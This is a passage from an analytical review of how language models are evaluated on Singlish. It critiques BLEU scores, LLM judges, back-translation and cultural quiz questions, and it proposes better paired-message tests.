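| Tml uintro their zao pai cai ar | Tomorrow you will introduce their most famous dish | Tomorrow I will sample their zao pai cai |

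The model translated *paiseh* as "sorry", which is one of its meanings but doesn't fit here. *Simi* is Hokkien for "what", and the model's "some" looks like a guess from the spelling. The model also had the sender asking the questions, though the message is about an interview and the interviewers will ask them. In the last example, the sender typed "u intro" as one word, and the model missed the "u".

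Sometimes the model's translation was closer to the original than the human reference was. In the message about quarrels that begins "Hehe cumi dnt mind much", the sender seems to be telling Cumi not to worry. The human reference has "Cumi did not mind much", which describes Cumi's reaction instead. The model wrote "do not mind much", which would have lowered its score because it differs from the reference.

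### Five models that did worse than copying

Ng and Chan tested five small open models from 2024 on their 300 messages. They gave each model two prompts. In the first, they told the model that the text was a Singlish text message and asked which languages it contained and which phrases belonged to each. In the second, they gave the model its own answer and asked for a translation into formal English.

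| | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation against the untranslated message | 0.436 | 0.925 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 0.363 | 0.931 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | 0.300 | 0.927 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.280 | 0.919 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.230 | 0.911 |
| Phi mini | 0.130 | 0.888 |

Ng and Chan calculated the BLEU score in the first row using the Singlish message as the reference and the human translation as the output. The score therefore reflects how much the human translators changed, which makes it nearly the same as Liu and colleagues' lower bound. Ng and Chan nevertheless call it an "oracle" and describe a large gap between it and Gemma's score, as if it were a high standard for a translator.

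This score only approximates the copy baseline, because the texts are swapped. Swapping them doesn't change the number of shared sequences, so only their lengths matter. The true baseline would be about 0.43 if the human translations were a fifth longer than the messages, and about 0.45 if they were a fifth shorter. Either way, a program that returned every message unchanged would have beaten all five models on BLEU.

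The models may still have understood some of the Singlish. The human translators had instructions to change as little as possible, but the prompt asked the models only for formal English, so a model that reworded a message correctly would score lower than one that barely changed it. Liu and colleagues' models could learn the linguists' preferred phrasing from 20,000 examples, so their higher BLEU scores are not evidence that they understood Singlish better than Gemma did.

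Gemma and Qwen scored slightly above the first row on BERTScore, and Ng and Chan conclude that Gemma largely kept the meaning. Gemma's version of the message about the school tour casts doubt on this, because it has the recipient showing the sender around and adds that it will be a long day, which the sender never wrote. Mistral's version includes a request that the recipient bring an admission ticket. Phi wrote a letter beginning "Dear Sir/Madam" that requests transport and accommodation for a school trip. Yet Phi's average BERTScore was only 0.043 below Gemma's, so a small difference in score can correspond to a very large difference in quality.

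The other four models did copy the date of the meeting correctly, and lost marks for it because of the mistake in the reference.

Scores also fell as the number of languages in a message rose, especially with more than two besides English. Ng and Chan attribute this to the difficulty of understanding several languages. But the human translators had to replace more words in those messages, so the copy baseline would have fallen too. To show that those messages were harder to translate, the scores would need to be compared with the copy baseline for each group of messages.

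### Naming the languages

The first prompt also tested how well models identify languages, and Ng and Chan sort the mistakes into three kinds. In some, the model named the right language but marked too many words. Llama labelled "other slot kana" as Malay, for example, although only *kana* is. In others, the model found the right phrase but named the wrong language, as when Llama called a Hokkien phrase Teochew. That mistake would matter little for translation, since the two are so close. Models also sometimes labelled plain English as a foreign language. Phi identified "wil nevr go unrecognized" as Malay, probably because of the spelling.

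The answer key was sometimes wrong too. The phrase "matter pata nai tha" appears to be Hindi, but the key lists it as Indonesian and Mistral labelled it Malay.

Ng and Chan were surprised that Llama, Mistral and Phi could identify some texts as Singlish, but the prompt had already told the models that the texts were Singlish. The results also leave out messages for which a model gave no answer or a badly formatted one. Llama gave the fewest usable answers, so its results cover the fewest messages.

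It isn't clear whether naming the languages helped with translation, because Ng and Chan tried only this one method and didn't test a version without the first prompt. Kumar and colleagues provide some evidence that it can help. They combined language detection with training in which a model fills in hidden words, and report that this beat their baseline model on two translation sets, including SEAT. A comparison with unchanged Singlish is also needed, because Ng and Chan's results show that a system can beat another model and still score below the unchanged text.

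### "Bo pian" word by word

Ng and Chan's best example of a fluent but wrong translation is Llama's version of "haha bo pian other slot kana book very fast le lol". The table shows Llama's wording next to the meaning of each part of the message.

| Singlish | What it contributes | Llama's wording |
|---|---|---|
| haha | The sender laughs off some bad luck | I'm laughing because |
| bo pian | There was no choice | I lost out on |
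| other slot | The other time slots, without a plural ending | another time slot |
| kana book | They got booked, which was unwelcome | but I managed to book it |
| very fast | Quickly | really quickly |
| le | This has now happened | (past tense) |
| lol | More laughter | (left out) |

Llama's translation has the sender losing a slot and then quickly booking it, which makes little sense. The main mistake is in *kana book*. The word *kana* shows that the slots got booked, so somebody else must have taken them. Without *kana*, an English reader sees only "other slot book very fast" and has to guess who did the booking. Llama's translation makes it the sender, as it did with the school tour.

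The first prompt may have contributed. Llama found Malay and Chinese in the message but not Hokkien, so it translated without a note that *bo pian* was Hokkien.

BLEU gives Llama's sentence a low score, but it would also give many correct translations low scores. Ng and Chan's reference translation is a 19-word sentence that starts "I did not have a choice in choosing this slot" and adds that the others were "booked out very quickly". The table shows how Llama's sentence and two invented translations score against this reference, using sequences of one and two words.

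| Translation | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's sentence | No | 0 |
| "No choice, all the other slots got booked really fast" | Yes | 0.14 |
| "I did not have a choice in choosing this slot, because I booked the other slots very quickly" | No | 0.80 |

The last translation makes the same mistake as Llama's about who booked the slots, but it scores nearly six times as high as the correct one because it copies the reference's phrasing.

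### A BLEU score of 65

Foo and Ng trained a translator on posts from Reddit and the Singapore forum HardwareZone. They translated 400 posts themselves and used them to train Moses, an older translation program, which then generated 4,500 more pairs. After two rounds of training on this artificial data, their system, based on OpenAI's small GPT-2 model, reached a BLEU score of 65, higher than the score of any of Liu and colleagues' models.

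Foo and Ng read the translations and found that many were wrong. They suspected that the overlap between Singlish and English had inflated the score. In one of their examples, an early version of the system returned "teacher call your mother, alamak how" unchanged, yet five of the six words also appear in the human translation. The sixth, *alamak*, is the only word in the sentence that isn't English.

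Even the translations that Foo and Ng count as correct can be incomplete. The system turned "I buay tahan the boss's jokes already" into "I cannot stand the boss's jokes already". It translated *buay tahan* correctly but kept the Singlish *already*. In standard English the sentence would be "I can't stand the boss's jokes any more". The human translation is identical to the system's, so the output would get a perfect BLEU score even though it keeps some Singlish grammar.

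Foo and Ng used the 400 translated posts as training data and don't describe a separate test set. If they calculated the score of 65 on any of the same posts, the system may have been partly repeating what it had learned.

They also checked whether translation preserved the mood of a post. A program classified the sentiment of 100 posts in the original Singlish, in their own translations and in the system's translations. Its labels for the system's translations matched its labels for the human ones 68.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent for the original Singlish. Neither percentage is possible with exactly 100 posts. They would fit 47 and 46 matches out of 69, so translating may have produced only one more match. The 100 posts were also among the 400 used for training.

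### Larger models in 2023

Wang and colleagues tested much larger models on their Singlish set, including the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They gave each model five differently worded instructions and used the median score, because the wording strongly affected some models' results. GPT-4 did best on most of the tests in SeaEval. Wang and colleagues plot the Singlish results in a chart with several other tests and don't discuss them separately.

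Their published example suggests that the copy baseline is high on this set too. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, 11 of the 18 words in the Singlish message about *maggi goreng* also appear in the reference translation. A model that had never seen *shiok* or *sedap*, the two words of praise, could still get most of the individual words right.

Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, and the other models in these experiments are older or much smaller than today's leading ones, so none of the scores is a fair estimate of how well the leading models handle Singlish.

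### Asking people, and asking about one thing

Human raters can accept a correct translation whatever words it uses. Six linguists rated translations of 100 of Liu and colleagues' test messages from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (good enough to serve as a reference). The best model averaged 3.41. The human translations, which served as the references for BLEU, averaged 3.87, well short of the top mark. Nobody rated the unchanged Singlish, so it's hard to tell how much the model improved on the original messages.

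An average rating doesn't show what went wrong. A more precise check would be to ask one question about each message and see whether the translation gives the right answer. Here are some questions for the messages above.

| Message about | Question | Correct answer | Answer from the model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The school tour | Who gives the tour? | Neither the sender nor the recipient | The sender (Llama) |
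| The time slots | Who booked the other slots? | Other people | The sender (Llama) |
| The interview | Who will ask questions? | The interviewers | The sender (BART-large) |
| Being nominated | How would the sender feel walking past? | Embarrassed | Sorry (BART-large) |

Every wrong answer here would count equally, whereas in a BLEU calculation swapping "they" for "I" changes only one word. The questions have to be written from the Singlish message, because the reference translation gives the wrong date for the school meeting, and someone working from it would mark the correct date as wrong.

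*Beyond BLEU* (2026) applies this approach to sign language translation, using a language model for the questions and answers. Its rankings were closer to human judges' than BLEU's were, and resemblance between the test references and the training data inflated its scores far less. The second advantage would help with Singlish, because Ng and Chan drew their messages from the same collection as Liu and colleagues.

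Liang and colleagues apply a related idea to translation. They assign a language model to each of their six aspects of Singlish, such as syntax or borrowed words, and the models draft, criticise and revise a sentence together. Liang and colleagues report that both automatic scores and human ratings supported the method.

### Language models as judges

Having a language model rate the translations is cheaper. *From Utterance to Vividity* (2026), a study of subtitle translation, compares four models' ratings with those of student translators. A Singlish test could borrow two features of its procedure. The judges saw the surrounding lines of dialogue, which would help them identify a missing subject. They also rated each set of translations four times in shuffled order, so that a translation couldn't benefit from its place in the list.

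The marking scheme would need changing, however. It gives 30 per cent of the marks for accuracy, 30 for sounding like everyday speech and 40 for vividness, so a vivid, natural-sounding translation that got the meaning entirely wrong could earn 70 per cent.

The main risk is that the judge misreads the Singlish in the same way as the translator. A judge that misread the message as saying the sender had booked the slot would accept Llama's sentence. Before relying on the judge's scores, researchers could test for this by giving it translations with known errors, including some that reverse who did what.

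### Translating there and back

In *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025) translated offensive Singlish comments into Chinese, Malay and Tamil and wanted to keep the rudeness. Models often soften insults, which makes the text useless for testing content filters. The team did not use models to judge the translations because earlier research had found them unreliable on dialects and mixed languages.

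One translation experiment began with 20 Singlish sentences, half of them harmful. Three models translated each one, and volunteers chose the best version or wrote their own over three rounds. For Chinese and Tamil, nine of the 20 winning translations came from a model. For Malay, only two did, because the volunteers often preferred colloquial spellings.

Ge and colleagues then compared four models using two measures that need no reference translation. For direct similarity, a program compared the lists of numbers that an OpenAI model produced for the Singlish sentence and its translation. For back-translation, the tested model translated its output back into Singlish, and the program compared the result with the original. GPT-4o mini did best, so they used it to translate a larger batch, with example translations in the prompt. People rated 200 of these translations from 1 to 5.

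| | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct similarity, human translations | 66.6 | 72.9 | 30.8 |
| Direct similarity, GPT-4o mini | 69.5 | 72.8 | 29.5 |
| Back-translation similarity, GPT-4o mini | 77.1 | 80.1 | 80.5 |
| Human rating, human translations | 4.07 | 4.08 | 3.30 |
| Human rating, GPT-4o mini | 3.83 | 4.09 | 2.49 |

Tamil had the highest back-translation score and by far the lowest human rating, possibly because a model can undo its own mistakes when translating back. If it turns an insult into an odd Tamil phrase and then translates that phrase back correctly, the Singlish is recovered even though the Tamil would baffle a Tamil speaker. A program that left the sentence in Singlish both times would score a perfect 100. Like BLEU, back-translation can therefore give a high score to a system that translates nothing.

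Even human translations into Tamil scored only 30.8 on direct similarity, so the score reflects how OpenAI's model handles Tamil more than how good the translations are. In Chinese, GPT-4o mini scored higher than the human translations on this measure, but the raters preferred the human ones.

The similarity scores were also not much help in choosing the prompt. Changing the number of example translations from five to twenty moved them by less than a point. Ge and colleagues name ten as the best number for Malay, but in their results ten had the lowest Malay score of the four numbers they tried.

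The human ratings have weaknesses too. There were five raters for Chinese but only two each for Malay and Tamil, and they rated just 20 human translations. The judgments also depended on who made them. Public-sector volunteers had rejected the models' Malay for 18 of the 20 sentences, yet the university students who did the final rating thought GPT-4o mini's Malay was as good as the volunteers' choices. Ge and colleagues note that the students were more comfortable with slang.

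Still, the two raters' strictness probably doesn't explain the whole Tamil result, because they gave the human translations 3.30. They said the machine translations were often too polite, with softened insults and little emotion, even where the basic meaning was right. Ge and colleagues add that many Hokkien and Malay loanwords in Singlish have no direct Tamil equivalent.

This affects the safety tests discussed earlier, because *Lost in Localization* reports the same ratings for the translations in RabakBench. Some of the Tamil messages may no longer have been abusive after GPT-4o mini translated them, so WildGuard's score of 2.3 on those messages may make it look worse at recognising abuse than it is.

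## Whether translation measures local cultural understanding

Better scoring would show more reliably which translations are right, but not what a right translation proves about the model. Wang and colleagues count their Singlish set as a test of cultural understanding because, they write, Singlish "requires a deep understanding of local practices". They don't spell out the argument, but it probably runs like this:

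- To translate a Singlish message correctly, a model has to know what the message means in its setting.
- What the message means in its setting depends on how people in Singapore live.
- A model that translates Singlish correctly therefore understands something about how people in Singapore live.

The argument also assumes that the score reflects correctness. BLEU can score a wrong translation above a right one, so suppose that careful human judges score the translations instead.

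Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define construct validity as the degree to which a test score provides evidence for claims about the ability in question. They and a team of expert reviewers examined 445 tests of language models and found that only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered any evidence of validity. According to *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025), most researchers working on cultural understanding are aiming for a system that knows cultural facts and applies them appropriately in particular situations. For example, Singaporeans reserve a table at a hawker centre by leaving a packet of tissues on it. Someone who understands the custom knows what the tissues mean and, on seeing them, looks for another table.

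A translation test could fail to measure local cultural understanding if its messages rarely depend on Singaporean life, or if a model can translate them without knowing anything about Singaporean life.

### A translator with a perfect dictionary

If a translator who has never met a Singaporean can complete a translation test with a perfect dictionary and grammar of Singlish, the test measures knowledge of the language and reveals little about cultural understanding.

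She would do well on most of the examples so far. She could learn from the dictionary that *blur* means confused and that "I send you home" is an offer of a lift, and from the grammar who scolded whom in "John give his boss scold". She might even manage the particles by using Jock Wong's paraphrases.

A translator might also misread exaggeration. *Why you so Singlish one?* (2005) argues that the particle *one* reflects a tendency among Singapore English speakers to speak definitively and to exaggerate. If someone says "you can die one" about undercooked food, a Singaporean may hear only strong advice to wait until it is cooked. A translator who knows only that *one* marks certainty might write "you will certainly die".

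The translator's dictionary could include a note about exaggeration, but it would also need many others, such as one explaining that asking a partner about a BTO flat can amount to a marriage proposal. A dictionary with every note she needed would also be a description of Singaporean life. If she could apply those notes to messages she had never seen, it would be odd to deny that she understood the culture just because she had learned it by reading, which is also how language models mostly learn.

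The thought experiment shows that messages differ in how much local knowledge is needed to translate them, not that translation is free of culture. Translating "Oh cat so cute" requires no local knowledge, "He very blur" requires knowing one word, and "BTO or not?" requires knowing a custom. Nobody seems to have counted how many messages of each kind the published test sets contain, and without that count an average score is weak evidence of whether a model understands local customs.

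Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested models on Igbo culture in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* and found a "stark dissociation between language fluency and cultural knowledge". Asking the questions in Igbo mainly made the models' language worse. It raised the cultural knowledge score of only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced. Singlish is much closer to standard English than Igbo is, so the language of the questions may matter less, but fluency in Singlish would still be weak evidence of knowledge about Singapore.

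### Correct translations without local knowledge

A model can translate a Singlish sentence correctly without understanding the custom behind it. At a crowded hawker centre, for example, one friend might say to another, "This table got tissue packet, we go find another one." A correct translation is "There's a packet of tissues on this table, so let's find another one." To produce it, a model has to know that *got* can mean "there is", but it doesn't have to know that people in Singapore reserve tables with tissue packets, which is why the friends need to look elsewhere.

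The words most closely tied to Singapore often need the least translating. Place names can stay as they are, as can names of dishes such as *maggi goreng*. *Stylistic Evolution and LLM Neutrality in Singlish Language* quotes a message from 2021 that reads "Omw to nex". Nex is a shopping mall, but "I'm on my way to nex" is a correct translation even if the model takes nex for a bar or a train station.

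Local knowledge sometimes helps with names. A model without knowledge of the mall *nex* might treat its name as a misspelling of "next" and write "I'm on my way to the next one." But a model that copies any word it doesn't recognise would also avoid this mistake, so a translation score doesn't show whether the model had local knowledge or just copied an unfamiliar word.

A model may also have seen the answers in training. Wang and colleagues' set is public, and their paper prints the *maggi goreng* message beside its translation. They also note that the developers of BLOOMZ, one of the models they tested, had fine-tuned it on data from some of SeaEval's other tests, which makes comparisons with other models unfair. Researchers could check for memorised answers by rewriting the messages, for example to praise a different dish and change the order of the sentences. A model that translates the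 original much better than the rewritten version has probably memorised the answer.

Translation errors are also hard to interpret. BART-large missed the "u" in "uintro", but someone who has known Singapore all their life could also misread it at a glance.

### Attitude, and why standard English is the target

If a reference translation leaves out the teasing in *bojio* or the resignation in *lor*, models score better when they leave it out too. Much of what a Singaporean understands from a message is how the sender feels and how close the two people are, and a test scored against such translations doesn't measure this.

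Ge and colleagues instead told their volunteers to choose translations that "keep the original meaning and feel" and match the casual, slangy tone. Researchers could ask for the same in English, but they would have to decide whose slang to use. If "Bro you got refined taste" became "Mate, you've got good taste", for example, the test would partly measure knowledge of London slang.

Translation into standard English also raises the question of who needs it. For *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs*, Lent, Ogueji and colleagues (2022) talked to experts on creole languages and surveyed 37 speakers about the technology they wanted. Speech tools were the most popular. Some speakers wanted translation, either to reach other parts of the world or, for Louisiana Creole, to help revive the language. The paper places Singlish among the languages whose speakers mostly also know the prestige language,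 and concludes that tools for informal situations such as dialogue would probably be more relevant to them.

This is weak evidence about Singaporeans in particular, because Lent and colleagues recruited people through Twitter and Reddit and don't say how many of the 37 spoke Singlish. Their reasoning is still sound. A Singaporean who texts a chatbot in Singlish wants a sensible reply and has little use for a standard English version of her own message. If she writes "Tomorrow I take off, where to makan near nex?", the model should suggest places to eat for someone with a day's leave, and the reply would show whether it had understood.

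*CultureConverse* (2026) tests models in multi-turn conversations about East and Southeast Asian cultures, and classes SeaEval as a "static" evaluation. Conversations are harder to mark than translations, which is a fair reason to have translation tests. Outsiders such as foreign colleagues and content moderators also need translations, and a translation test score is evidence of how well a model serves them.

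### A quiz about coffee and tea

Wang and colleagues also test cultural knowledge directly with SG-Eval, a set of 102 multiple-choice questions about Singapore. Linguists gathered the questions for SG-Eval and its sister sets from sources such as residents' suggestions, government websites, history textbooks and heritage materials. The questions are in standard English, so a model can answer them without understanding Singlish grammar.

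This set includes the question about which of four drinks has the most calories. The table shows what Wang and colleagues' worked solution implies about each drink.

| Drink | What the name conveys | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Teh O | Tea without milk | Tea, sugar |
| Teh Siew Dai | Tea, less sweet | Tea, condensed milk, less sugar |
| Kopi | Coffee | Coffee, condensed milk |
| Kopi C | Coffee with evaporated milk | Coffee, evaporated milk, sugar |

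Tea and coffee have almost no calories, so the difference comes from the milk and sugar. Drinks made with condensed milk have more calories because it contains a lot of sugar. *Siew dai* reduces the sugar in the tea, so the official answer is *kopi*.

These ingredients don't support that answer. The solution lists ordinary *teh* as tea with condensed milk and sugar, but *kopi* as coffee with condensed milk alone. If *siew dai* only reduces the added sugar, the tea still has all its condensed milk and perhaps a little sugar, so it has at least as many calories as the coffee. The official answer is right only if the drink maker also uses less condensed milk, as many stalls do. A model could therefore get the question wrong by following the printed steps carefully, or get it right without knowing the drinks by guessing that the one with the plainest name was the richest.

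Another question asks for the least suitable gift to bring a Singaporean family at Lunar New Year, from a pineapple, cash, two oranges or a red packet. The answer is cash. The Hokkien word for pineapple sounds like good fortune arriving, oranges are lucky and given in pairs, and a red packet is the proper way to give money. This is a much better question, because someone who knows that Singaporeans give money at New Year but not how they give it would get it wrong. However, the customs are Chinese, and Malays and Indians make up more than a fifth of citizens. Zhou and colleagues found that 36 per cent of 57 papers on culture and language models defined cultures by nationality, although many included the caveat that nations aren't culturally uniform.

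Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues (2025) call SeaEval "top-down" and say it mainly tests facts and general local knowledge. Their own collection of tests for Southeast Asian languages, *SEA-HELM*, uses 150 Filipino prompts that native speakers helped write about situations they might meet in daily life. Their criticism fits the calorie question better than the gift question, which a guest might need to answer.

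The multiple-choice format also makes scores hard to interpret. Uzor and colleagues warn that models can choose the right answer by pattern-matching, without understanding the question. *MyCulture* (2025), a test of 2,600 questions about Malaysia, reports that models' accuracy fell by more than 17 per cent when the questions no longer listed options. *CulturalBench* (2024) keeps the options but turns each question into four true-or-false judgements, and the model must get all four right. Random guessing would pass one question in four in the usual format, but only one in sixteen in this one.

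The test has only 102 questions, so small improvements mean little. In *CRAFT* (2024), a study by some of the same researchers, training a model on Singaporean cultural material raised its score on questions about Singapore from 62.6 to 68.3 per cent. That is about six more correct answers, and the standard error of a score near 65 per cent on a test of this length is almost five points. The training material included a question about a hotel on Orchard Road whose towers date from 1971 and 1973. Learning such facts may well help a model answer quiz questions, but not understand a message from a friend.

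If SG-Eval and the translation set measured the same understanding, models should rank similarly on both. Wang and colleagues ran both tests on the same models but don't report this comparison. Similar rankings would not settle the question, because a stronger model usually does better at everything. A more informative result comes from SG-Eval's Chinese counterpart. Baichuan-2, a model from China, beat GPT-4 on its questions about Chinese culture, even though GPT-4 did better on most of the other tests. Something other than general ability must have helped Baichuan-2, but that may have been its command of Chinese, the language of the questions.

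### Asking models to write Singlish

A model that writes its own Singlish has no source text to supply the content. It has to work out what a Singaporean would mention and how they would say it, so its mistakes may show gaps in its cultural understanding that translation would not.

In *Prompting Multilingual Large Language Models to Generate Code-Mixed Texts* (2023), Yong, Zhang and colleagues asked five models for sentences about food, family, traffic, weather and artificial intelligence, some in Singlish and others in English mixed with one of six languages, such as Malay or Tamil. ChatGPT and the related model davinci-003 produced Singlish up to 96 per cent of the time, while BLOOMZ and Flan-T5-XXL almost never did.

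The 96 per cent is less impressive than it looks because a sentence counted as Singlish if it contained a Singlish expression, such as an interjection. Adding *lah* to a standard English sentence could have been enough. ChatGPT's Singlish also did well when native speakers rated how natural it sounded, with the top mark for sentences they could imagine saying themselves. But all the raters were AI researchers, whose own speech may not be typical.

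In a sentence that mixed English and Malay, ChatGPT compared family ties to "sotong and chilli sauce", or squid with chilli sauce. The sentence was grammatical, but native speakers couldn't see what squid had to do with family. Yong and colleagues warn that people who don't speak the language would struggle to notice such errors in meaning, and advise researchers to have native speakers check generated text before using it.

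One of ChatGPT's Singlish sentences about food begins "Wah, the hawker center got so many sedap food", lists three famous dishes and ends "can die for sia". A Singaporean recommending a stall would be more likely to say "die die must try". The sentence sounds like an outsider's idea of a Singaporean, which fits Zhou and colleagues' argument that systems that collect facts from online discussion of a culture mostly learn the stereotypes in that discussion.

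In Anthropology News (2024), the anthropologist Joshua Babcock describes how a Singaporean he calls Li asked ChatGPT for a joke in Singlish in February 2023. The first joke, about taking a ladder to a hawker centre to try "high-class cuisine", was in standard English, so Li asked where the Singlish was. The second had two uncles at a coffee shop, several particles and a pun on chicken rice that Li found illogical. After more complaints, ChatGPT produced a joke about an *ang moh* who reports his coffee to the police because he has heard that it was "mugging" at the coffee shop. In Singapore, "mugging" means studying hard. Li conceded that this joke was quite good.

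The successful joke uses standard grammar and no particles. It works because an ordinary English word has a local meaning that the foreigner doesn't know. A program that looked for particles would have rated the joke about chicken rice higher. But Li had corrected ChatGPT several times by then, and ChatGPT may have been repeating a joke from its training text, so the joke is weak evidence of local understanding.

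Li then asked for the joke in Manglish. Commenters disagreed about how the Malaysian and Singaporean versions would differ. A commenter on a similar post said there was almost no difference in Johor Bahru, just across the strait from Singapore. A model that writes excellent Singlish might therefore have learned much of it from Malaysians, so its Singlish would be weak evidence that it knows about Singapore in particular.

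### Messages from another decade

Singlish has also changed while the test sets have stayed the same. *Stylistic Evolution and LLM Neutrality in Singlish Language* compares messages from 2012 to 2021. For each pair of years, the researchers took 13,877 messages from each and trained a program to tell which year a message came from. They turned the program's accuracy into a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − 2 × |accuracy − 0.5|

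The similarity is 1 if the program can't tell the years apart and is right half the time, and 0 if it is always right. Neighbouring years averaged 0.84, which means the program dated about 58 per cent of the messages correctly. The similarity fell steadily as the gap between years grew, reaching 0.54 for years nine apart, but the program was still right only about 73 per cent of the time.

Topics hardly changed over the decade, so the program was picking up style. Message length was the strongest clue, and particles became less frequent after 2016. The researchers illustrate the shift with two people's complaints about stress, "No I will stress until die one" from 2013 and "I really nvr feel so stress about anything before" from 2020. The samples don't follow the same writers over time, so some of the difference may come from who was texting.

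The messages used by Liu and colleagues and by Ng and Chan date from March 2015 at the latest, and some are probably from 2003. A model's score on them therefore measures how well it understands the way students texted then. The local facts in the messages also go out of date. Nex opened in 2010, so a message from 2003 could not mention someone being on the way there. Zhou and colleagues point out that people constantly remake a culture while tests of it remain fixed collections of facts. Researchers could partly fix this with little effort by recording the date of every message, reporting scores by year and adding new messages regularly.

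The study also tested whether small models could write Singlish that was both authentic and neutral, meaning no closer to one year than to another. Four models, and fine-tuned versions of two of them, had to continue a conversation that opened with "Eh bro, you going out later or not?" At their most authentic settings, most of the models couldn't do both at once. A small DeepSeek model was neutral, but only because it wrote lines like "Okay, so you're going to go out later", which aren't Singlish and so belong to no year. Mistral was the most authentic model before fine-tuning, but its messages were closer to some years than others. SeaLLM, a model trained for Southeast Asia, did pass the neutrality test with fairly authentic messages, and a fine-tuned Qwen was both authentic and neutral with two of the four prompts.

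Neutrality is a strange goal for a model, though, because people write in the style of their time. A real student texting in 2013 would have failed the test. It would be more useful to ask a model for a message from a particular year and check whether the program dates it correctly.

### Pairs of messages that differ by one local fact

Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers measure the parts of a complex ability separately and control for skills they don't mean to test. For Singlish, this could mean writing pairs of messages that have the same grammar and nearly the same words, but only one of which depends on a local fact. The model would answer a question about each message instead of translating it.

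| Depends on a local fact? | Message | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | This table got people, we go find another one | Why are they leaving? | People are sitting there |
| Yes | This table got tissue packet, we go find another one | Why are they leaving? | Somebody has reserved it |
| No | Doctor say cannot take milk, so I order teh o | Does the drink fit the advice? | Yes |
| Yes | Doctor say cannot take sugar, so I order teh o | Does the drink fit the advice? | No, it comes with sugar |

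A model that understands Singlish but knows little about Singapore would do well on the first and third messages and badly on the others. Models can still get questions like the last one wrong. *RegioZH* (2026), a test of regional varieties of Chinese, quotes a model that mistook *kopi po* for *kopi o* and described it as strong black coffee without sugar. *Kopi po* is weak coffee, and *kopi o* normally comes with sugar.

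Each message should also have a standard English version, such as "There's a packet of tissues on this table, so let's find another one." This gives four scores. The numbers below are invented.

| | Ordinary messages | Messages that depend on a local fact |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 95 | 70 |
| Singlish | 88 | 50 |

Here the model scores 95 on ordinary messages in standard English. Its score falls by 7 points when those messages are in Singlish, and by 25 points when standard English messages depend on a local fact. If the two losses simply added together, the model would score 63 on Singlish messages that depend on a local fact, but it scores only 50. The 13-point gap would suggest that the model knows some facts about Singapore but fails to use them when it reads Singlish. An ordinary translation test would mostly detect the 7-point loss.

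The test would need to be fairly large. With 100 messages per score, the standard error of that 13-point figure would be about 8 points if the four scores were independent, and halving it would take about 400 messages per score. Bean and colleagues found that only 16 per cent of the tests they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

People should take the test before any model does. Singaporeans should get nearly everything right, and English speakers elsewhere, given a glossary of the Singlish words, should get only the ordinary messages right. If many Londoners worked out that the tissues meant the table was reserved, researchers would have to drop that pair, because common sense would be enough to answer it. If only Chinese Singaporeans could answer a question, researchers should label it as a question about Chinese customs in Singapore.

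Researchers would also need to keep the messages private and change the details from year to year. For example, people reserve tables with umbrellas as well as tissues, and a model that had only memorised the fact about tissues might not recognise the custom with an umbrella.

A translator in Oslo could answer a question about local culture without any local knowledge if the glossary contains the answer. Asking whether *teh o* contains sugar tests local knowledge if the glossary defines it as "tea without milk", but only reading if the definition is "tea with sugar but no milk". Researchers should therefore publish the glossary along with the scores.
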